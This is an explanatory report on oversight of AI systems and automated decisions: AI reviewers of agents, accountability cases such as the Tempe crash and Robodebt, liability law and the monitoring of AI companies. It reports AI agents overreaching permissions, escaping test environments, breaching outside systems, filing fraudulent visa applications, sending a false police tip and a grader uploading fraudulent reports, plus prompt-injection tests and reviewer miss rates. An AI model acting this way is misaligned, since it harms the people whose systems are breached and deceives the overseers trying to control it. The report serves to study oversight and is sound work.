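An independent person might catch mistakes that an agent and its AI reviewer both make. The two models often come from the same company and have similar training, so if an agent wrongly treats a vague request as permission to delete something, its reviewer may do the same. Anthropic's results give this concern some support. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for example because the user had approved a similar action earlier. Overreaching agents make much the same mistake. However, Anthropic didn't measure whether the reviewer was especially likely to miss errors by related models.

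Developers can reduce the overlap by giving the reviewer different information. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages it has read. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into approving something, as the agent in the July incident nearly did with the student. The company found that including this material made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. Without it, though, the reviewer sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail or invented it.

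Another option is to use a model from a different company. One developer in the Microsoft interviews gave two agents the same task and trusted the answer more when they agreed. That helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes, and he had no way of knowing whether they did. Related models don't always miss the same problems. The student in the July incident used Claude to help assess malicious code that another Claude model had submitted.

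Outside testing can expose weaknesses that neither the agent nor the reviewer would reveal. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's reviewer with synthetic examples of harmful actions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, it missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. The second round included attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the reviewer hadn't simply learned to recognise the old ones.

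In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did what the attacker wanted in 19% of attempts when it had unrestricted access, and in 5.8% when OpenAI's automated reviewer was on. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but that is little evidence of how well Anthropic's reviewer works, because the models resisted more than 99.9% of attacks without it.

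In Anthropic's experiment, people missed most of the commands that the AI reviewer caught and almost all of those it missed, so comparing AI reviewers with an ideal human would be misleading. To stop commands like the 110 that got past both, a firm needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on human or AI judgment, such as denying the agent access to the live database.

Such barriers matter more when an agent is persistent. If a dangerous action had an 11% chance of getting past the reviewer on each independent attempt, an agent with three attempts would succeed about 30% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a reviewer that blocks a dangerous action once is likely to block it again. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. By then the user may not have looked at the agent's work for hours, and the first request they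 see will be one that the reviewer has already flagged as suspicious.

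## Who is held responsible when oversight fails

Suppose an employee clicks "approve" and an AI agent then deletes the company's customer records. The employee's name is in the log, so the company knows whom to ask. Some people defend human oversight because it makes somebody accountable, even if overseers catch few errors.

The argument is that a person made the decision and could have decided otherwise, so that person can answer for the result.

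The first premise is doubtful for a human on the loop, because someone who watches a system and misses a fault hasn't decided anything. Even an approval may mostly reflect someone else's earlier decision, such as that of a manager who told a clerk to get through 300 claims a day.

The second premise holds only if the person had the time, information and authority to refuse. The European Commission took a similar position in draft guidelines on the AI Act, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026). Under the draft guidelines, adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category if that person can't overturn its output in practice.

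Even when both premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. A clerk who approved one wrong refusal can answer for approving it, but can't explain the designers' choices or compensate everyone affected if the software made that mistake 400,000 times.

Defenders can reply that blaming the clerk doesn't make the manager any less responsible. They are right in principle, but investigators and the public may lose interest in the manager once they have blamed the clerk.

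Some overseers can answer for a decision more fully than others. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein distinguishes laws that treat the overseer as a final decision-maker, as a system operator or as an input to a supply chain, and argues that each distributes accountability differently. A judge who reads the file and gives reasons for a sentence can largely answer for it, but someone hired to watch a machine usually can't answer for its decisions to the same extent.

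### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that human operators can absorb blame and so protect a technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Responsibility falls on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over what happened.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error". The operators did make a serious mistake, but other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had tolerated a troublesome filter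 for weeks rather than shut down the reactor.

Elish doesn't think this happens after every accident. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only when patients reported pain, and the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news immediately and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

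### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

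| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detects Herzberg but classes her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 seconds | The car leaves a bend, and an attentive driver could now see her |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determines that a collision is imminent, but doesn't brake hard |
| About 1 second | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez starts to steer away |

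The software changed its classification of Herzberg several times and discarded the record of where she had been each time, so it never predicted her path. Uber's engineers hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. To avoid braking for false alarms, they had also made it wait a second before any emergency braking. It wouldn't brake hard just to soften a crash it couldn't prevent; they relied on the driver to do that.

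Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB found that her phone was streaming a television show throughout. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone (Newsday, 2023). The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

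Uber had removed or neglected several other protections. Five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking. According to Volvo's simulations, that braking might have prevented the crash. A camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, weak state oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors. The agency doesn't assign legal blame, which was up to prosecutors. In March 2019, county attorney Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, without giving reasons in the letter. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating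 Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, Fortune (2019) reported.

Vasquez is a less sympathetic example than the operators at Three Mile Island. The road was visible and she had been through Uber's training, but she looked away for long periods. However, the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and said people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Uber should therefore have planned for a distracted driver.

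When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car, kept the Volvo's automatic braking on and installed a camera that alerts supervisors when a driver looks away. Vasquez couldn't have made any of these changes. Her conviction may lead other safety drivers to put their phones away, but it gives companies little reason to pay for a second driver.

### Robodebt

A more attentive overseer could have saved a life in Tempe, but checking cases one at a time could not have fixed the fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

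The scheme, which began in 2015, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. Averaging would make it look as if they had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight they were out of work. Unless they could produce old payslips, they could receive a demand for money they didn't owe.

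Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. Compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to the Royal Commission's report, as quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). Later versions of the scheme brought more staff back into the process, as BTW Media notes, but an officer who checked a debt against the scheme's own rule would have found the sum correct even though the rule was unlawful.

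LSJ reports that the social services department warned in January and February 2015, before the Robodebt scheme started, that the law would need to change. The Cabinet proposal didn't disclose the plan to use averaging. The scheme had attracted heavy criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024).

Independent reviewers caught the error. The Canberra Times reported that in 431 cases going back to 2016, members of an appeals tribunal weren't satisfied that averaged debts were accurate. In another 114, they accepted averaging. The department didn't appeal the decisions it lost and continued to average other people's incomes. Tribunal members could cancel the debt of a person who appealed, but they couldn't stop the scheme.

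Government minister Bill Shorten put the number of victims at 433,000. The scheme wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). The tribunal decisions therefore amount to roughly one for every 800 victims.

The prime minister apologised for robodebt in 2020, and a Royal Commission made 57 recommendations in July 2023. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, on top of about A$112 million paid in 2022. The New Daily (2026) reported about 125,000 registered claimants, so the new compensation averages A$3,800 each. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

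Individual officials have faced much milder consequences. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found in *Operation Myrtleford*, published in March 2026, that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One misled another department in 2015, and the other misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission didn't refer either person to prosecutors, partly because criminal courts can't admit key statements from its investigation.

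### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly between 2005 and 2019. An early official estimate was about 26,000, but the number of recognised victims later rose well above that. Many had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature or failing to pay part of their own contribution. The authority read the law as requiring them to repay the whole year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. Some families lost their homes.

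From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check for fraud. Amnesty International investigated the model in 2021 and found that it treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. An official reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores but was not told why the model had selected them, and so had little chance of noticing the discrimination. The all-or-nothing repayment rule would have applied even if the model had been fair.

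A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed around 2014 that the tax authority was stopping payments to many clients of the same childminding agency. The National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017, and two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws pursued the story from 2018. The country's highest administrative court supported the harsh repayment rule until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The government offered each affected family at least €30,000, and the data protection authority later fined the tax authority millions of euros. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

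Both scandals continued for years after someone first noticed the problem. The people who noticed it could help individual claimants or publish criticism, but they had no power to suspend the system.

### Green's second objection and his alternative

Green surveyed oversight laws and found little evidence that people can do what those laws require. Green also argues that the laws make matters worse, because promising human review reassures the public about software that an agency shouldn't be using at all, and shifts responsibility from the leaders who chose the software to the staff who operate it.

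Agencies and vendors can then promote an algorithm's strengths while holding the people who use it responsible for its errors. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get, but called it a "second opinion" when people objected. In Detroit, police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had said the system was wrong about 96% of the time.

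Responsibility can also return to the institution, as it did in Detroit. In a 2024 settlement with the man, Robert Williams, the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone solely because of a facial-recognition match. Reaching that settlement took a lawsuit and more than four years.

Green wants government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it. They would first have to show that the use doesn't cross a "red line", as some critics think predictive policing does. They would then consider how much the decision depends on individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little judgment and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green accepts mostly automated decisions and thinks too much human involvement could make them worse.

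If the agency plans to rely on people to oversee the system, it would need evidence that they can, from experiments first with laypeople and then with the professionals who will use it. After adopting the system, it would keep monitoring them, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

Under Green's proposal, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green bases this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. Approval would make it harder for leaders to blame an operator later, because their own reasons for choosing the system would be on record.

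A test on old files would probably have exposed Robodebt's averaging within weeks. But Cabinet approved Robodebt, which shows that approval offers little protection when the people seeking it hide the main fact. Publication seems the more important part of Green's proposal, because welfare lawyers would have recognised the problem. The Royal Commission also wanted agencies to make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

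The Dutch case is harder for Green's argument. Parliament had wanted a tough approach to benefit fraud, so an elected body might have knowingly approved the system. Courts or fixed legal limits have to protect people whom the majority is willing to treat badly.

### The case for keeping a person

Green would keep human oversight where evidence supports it, which might include some of the arrangements described earlier, such as the Allegheny hotline. Others want to make the overseers more reliable.

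Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from the same evidence that overseers are fallible. He proposes treating them as democracies treat officials, whom nobody is supposed to trust blindly. Overseers would have to justify their decisions and serve for limited terms. Groups would make some decisions, and courts could review the results. Limited terms might keep overseers from gradually becoming careless, but they would also remove people who had learned where the system goes wrong.

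These measures would help with a lazy or biased reviewer, but wouldn't have helped much with Robodebt unless somebody had the power to question the averaging rule as well as each debt.

Another reason to keep a person involved doesn't depend on how many errors they catch. Someone who receives a wrong demand needs to be able to explain their situation to a person who can cancel it. They may know facts that no database contains, such as that their employer went bankrupt and left no payslips. The tribunal gave the people in the 431 cases that chance, though it did little for everyone else.

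Terry Carney, a tribunal member who ruled against Robodebt, argues in *Australian Social Services Scandals* (2026) that Australian law now handles individual social-security grievances well but that reform hasn't adequately addressed systemic harm. An agency could connect the two by requiring a review of the whole system after a set number of appeals on the same ground. If Australia had set that number at 50, the tribunal would have triggered a review long before its 431st decision.

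### Liability law

The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, was one of two laws the EU planned to help people claim compensation for harm from AI. It would have made it easier to prove that a provider's or deployer's fault had caused the harm. The Commission dropped it from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and Bauer reports that no replacement is planned.

The other law, the revised Product Liability Directive, survived, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market after that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. They must still show a defect, damage and a causal link, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult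 and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

Suppose defective head-scan software misses a bleed and the radiologist misses it too. Under the directive, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to the radiologist's mistake. For physical injuries, this rule directly counters the moral crumple zone.

But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It wouldn't help someone who suffered only discrimination or financial loss, such as a rejected job applicant or a person wrongly told they owe a benefits debt. Claims against the hospital or employer that used the system still depend mostly on national law.

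Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, expects contracts to largely settle who is responsible until the AI Act's high-risk rules apply in December 2027. A provider could promise a large payment if its human oversight fails, which would be costly for a provider whose oversight is a sham. But courts may refuse to enforce a payment far above the actual loss, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human skill as a reason to enforce one.

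American courts have begun to consider whether responsibility extends beyond the person closest to the decision. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the company that supplied screening software to employers that had rejected him. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

Prosecutors had concentrated on drivers in earlier crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver's attention. In 2022, they charged one driver with vehicular manslaughter over a crash that killed two people in California. In August 2025, a civil jury in Miami found a driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a crash that killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had Autopilot on and was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243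 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

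## Who monitors AI companies and what they can see

Courts usually act after a company's product has hurt someone. Acting earlier requires someone outside the company to know what its systems are doing. Outsiders know little about general-purpose AI beyond what the companies choose to tell them. In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems, submitted fraudulent visa applications and sent the police a false tip about a murder. The developers usually discovered these incidents themselves, but often months later.

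### The EU's AI Office and the UK's institute

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers to inspect AI companies. Under the AI Act, it supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other systems, such as hiring software. The Office can demand a company's technical documents. If those aren't enough, it can test the model or appoint outside experts to do so, and the company must provide access. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

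Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the Office. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. These duties began in August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, after most of the year's known incidents had happened. The Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on other matters, such as encouraging businesses to adopt AI.

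AISI, the UK's institute, has more money for testing than its American counterpart, which receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). But AISI has no legal power to demand anything. Companies voluntarily let it test some models before release, and they could stop. Even a well-funded tester can lose track of a model, as AISI did during its July test.

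### The American testing centre

That counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the US Commerce Department. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Leading companies began voluntarily sharing details of their models with the center under President Biden.

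The centre hired a director in April 2026, but he was fired within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, urged policymakers to give it more money and support.

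In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. ABC News later reported that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and funding. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which has happened while the centre publishes nothing.

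### The SI Force and its December deadline

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe four voluntary steps, including internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. The accord left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

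Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon official. Trump didn't specify what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

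- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The commitment is voluntary. A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The standards aren't due until a month after the auditor is hired, so an auditor who starts promptly might have nothing to audit against. The standards will also be the company's own.

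### State transparency and reporting laws

The Trump administration has treated much AI regulation as an obstacle in a race with China, but states have continued to pass laws, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. California, New York and Illinois now have laws aimed at large frontier developers. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar, except that Illinois also requires outside audits.

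California's law took effect in January 2026. Developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a shorter normal deadline of 72 hours.

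But these deadlines apply only to some incidents, and almost certainly not to a false police tip. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The deadline also starts only when the company discovers the incident, so a company that takes four months to notice one and reports it the next day has complied. The public may learn little from reports to California, since the state plans to publish only an annual, anonymised summary.

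Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July 2026 that covers independent evaluation and reporting (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The bill's drafters will have to settle definitions, which has proved difficult before. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a proposed framework, cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after that law passed, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

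### What outside auditors check

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* says that an audit under the Illinois law checks whether a developer has complied with its own published framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. If a framework says that the company "may" consult outside experts, the company passes whether or not it consults anyone. A company that promised to consult experts before every release, and missed one, would fail despite having been more careful.

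The White House accord could lead to a more demanding audit because it covers whether the controls work. A control can comply with the company's rules and still fail to stop anything. However, the company picks the auditor and will presumably pay for the audit, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

There may also be too few auditors. In July 2025, the bill that became California's law would have required annual audits starting in 2030. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the delay was meant to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The final law left out the requirement. In August 2026, the legislature approved SB 813, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). The bill would create a commission to set standards and procedures for AI auditors, so companies wouldn't be alone in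 deciding what an audit involves.

Some outside evaluators see much more than a compliance auditor would. In July, Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, would have access to every transcript of the tests in question and could run the models involved. But METR would get that access only if Anthropic chose to offer it.

### What the companies' own teams can see

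No government body has access comparable to that of a company's safety team, which can examine unreleased models and the full record of every test. The team can usually also see how customers use the company's service, though some business customers have contracts that limit what data the company may keep.

An AI company can hold records of an incident for months without reading them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's search of 141,006 test runs for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet when they weren't supposed to. The search started on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months.

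Both companies have since increased their monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that monitors tests as they run, blocks attempts to escape the test environment and alerts a person. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all its testing and reinforcement learning (training by reward), which implies that some of this work was previously unmonitored.

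### What each source of information can miss

Testing before release can catch dangerous abilities while the company still has time to fix them, but testers can find only the behaviour they manage to provoke, and some models recognise that they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that several of the most serious risks, including loss of control, have no agreed evaluation methods. The framework the institute criticises would have CAISI develop those methods with the companies CAISI evaluates. Testing can also be dangerous. Many of the 2026 incidents happened during training or tests, so a regulator that began watching at release would have missed them.

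Monitoring AI systems in use can reveal problems that no tester thought of. A company can monitor its own service, but it can't see what happens when someone downloads an open model and runs it privately. The company may also lack the context to recognise a problem. For example, an agent that fills in a government form looks much the same whether or not a real applicant asked it to.

An incident report can warn other companies, as OpenAI's did in July. But somebody must first notice the incident and decide that it qualifies for reporting. Even the people affected may not notice. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations, and the two that Anthropic could initially contact hadn't detected anything.

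Whistleblowers matter most when a company knows about a problem and hides it. California protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger, and the AI Office has a confidential reporting channel. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also introduced a process for staff to report safety issues internally. But employees can't report a problem that nobody in the company knows about, and companies seem to have been unaware of most of the incidents disclosed in 2026 for the first few months.

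### How the 2026 incidents came to light

| Incident | When it happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during tests | From April | Anthropic found the earliest after about three months |
| An Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic found them in late September |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | June | The Australian government learned of it in September |
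| An OpenAI model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency | 26 June | OpenAI found out in September |
| A Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip | July | Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it |
| An OpenAI model that grades other models tried to upload fraudulent reports | 6 October | OpenAI published the case within ten days |

The disclosures began on 21 July, when OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic told its testing partner and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, published its account three days later, and later found a fourth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that all four incidents arose in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner brought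 specialist expertise, but neither it nor Anthropic had noticed that the test machines were connected to the internet.

OpenAI published six more cases of AI misbehavior on 16 September and promised to disclose incidents systematically. It also said the industry hadn't solved monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them.

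In one case that OpenAI rated critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. The AI system that graded the model's work didn't consistently flag the behaviour. OpenAI's report didn't name the website, so readers couldn't tell which government was affected.

In the Medicare breach, the Australian government spent about three months unaware that an OpenAI agent had got into one of its data portals. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The American state laws would have helped little, because they require companies to report to state agencies but don't require them to warn foreign governments.

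Anthropic told the US State Department about the visa applications on 8 October, one or two weeks after finding them. The department hadn't processed any of them. The false tip in Philadelphia had also done little damage, because ordinary filtering had marked it as spam without anyone there needing to know that an AI was responsible. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police still called the two-month delay "unacceptable". A more convincing tip could have taken up weeks of detectives' time or led them to an innocent person.

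Most of these disclosures seem to have been voluntary. OpenAI presented its page as an effort to be more transparent, and Anthropic began its July review on its own initiative. But on 9 October, after Anthropic reported the visa applications, the SI Force declared that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement didn't explain how the government would enforce this or penalise a company that stayed silent. Companies also can't report incidents they haven't discovered.

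The October grader case was discovered much faster than the earlier ones, which may mean that OpenAI's new monitoring works. But this is only one case, and any October incident that OpenAI hadn't yet found would be missing from its page.

### Whether companies can monitor themselves

Critics of self-monitoring point to companies' incentives. A company that finds a serious problem decides whether to disclose it and how to describe it, knowing that the news may drive away customers and invite regulation. In July, Anthropic called its three incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that the test setup was more to blame than the model's behaviour. In September, it gave a harsher assessment, calling the models' actions misaligned and reporting that one model still took offensive actions when the company edited the transcript to make it clearer that the targets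 were real.

The company deserves some credit for publishing the less flattering conclusion. But for more than a month, the public had only the milder one, and nobody outside the company could correct it.

Defenders of self-monitoring reply that only the companies have the access and expertise to do it. The 2026 record partly supports them. In the cases where the discoverer is known, the developer found the incident rather than a regulator. A centre with $10 million a year and no permanent director couldn't have searched hundreds of millions of transcripts.

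Outsiders reading a sample would also probably have missed Anthropic's three July incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 test runs. An auditor who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Somebody has to search all the records with automated tools, and the company is the obvious candidate.

The remaining question is who checks that the company has searched its records. Outsiders can gain access too, since Anthropic could offer its transcripts to METR and the AI Office can demand access by law. Expertise is harder to share, but an auditor doesn't need to understand a model as well as its developer does to ask when the company last searched its records, what it searched for and what it left out. Both OpenAI and Anthropic would have found those questions awkward in June 2026.

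With the company's agreement, an auditor could also test the safety team's search by planting harmless records of forbidden behaviour among the real ones and measuring how many the team found and how quickly. None of the laws or pledges currently requires companies to measure how much their monitoring catches.

Under the present rules, a company can be better off not searching. Anthropic searched, found 20 visa applications and received a public warning from the White House. A company that hadn't searched would have had nothing to report and attracted no criticism. A duty to search within a fixed period would remove that advantage, and the companies could include this duty in the internal standards they have promised by 31 January.

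## How AI is restricted: bans, required human control, release approval and limits on pace

Finding a dangerous AI system does little good unless someone can stop it. Governments can ban a use of AI, allow it only under human control, require approval before a company releases a model, or limit how fast companies develop new models.

| Restriction | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
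| Ban | A prohibited use | National authorities | Article 5 of the EU AI Act |
| Required human control | Use in a sensitive role, such as a weapon | For weapons, mostly the armed forces themselves | US Directive 3000.09 |
| Release approval | Plans to release a highly capable model | A licensing agency | The proposed MONITOR Act |
| Limit on pace | Fast-growing capabilities, or AI that helps to build AI | A government testing centre | The proposed SAFE AI Act |

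### Banned uses

Article 5 of the AI Act contains ten prohibitions, eight of which have applied since February 2025. These eight cover harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting crime from a person's profile alone, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. They also cover reading emotions at work or school, inferring traits such as race or political opinions from biometric data, and live facial recognition by police in public places, though some of these have exceptions. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the other two took effect on 2 December 2026 and cover non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine for breaking any of the ten is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is whichever is lower.

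A ban doesn't depend on someone monitoring the system attentively, but two of the Article 5 bans have exceptions that rely on human oversight. Police may not use software to predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling, but they may use it to support a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime. An officer who looks for those facts only after seeing the software's score would defeat the purpose of this condition. The exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition normally require a judge or an independent authority to approve the use beforehand.

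Authorities also have to find out that someone has broken a ban. People who discover fake intimate images of themselves can complain, but employees may never know that a program is using their webcam video to infer their emotions.

### Human control of weapons

The US Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human in the loop. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces can use them. The directive exempts from this review some defensive systems that a person supervises, such as those that protect a ship or base from incoming missiles.

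Campaigners for stricter rules prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 popularised in 2013. "Meaningful" suggests a minimum amount of human judgment, whereas "appropriate" allows the required amount to shrink when a weapon has to react quickly. Neither term specifies how much time a person needs or what they have to check.

In one documented failure involving a defensive system, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet in March 2003, killing both crew members, after the system classified the jet as an incoming missile. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew lacked a wider picture of the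 airspace. They had also been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They had the authority to hold fire but almost no independent information that would have given them reason to.

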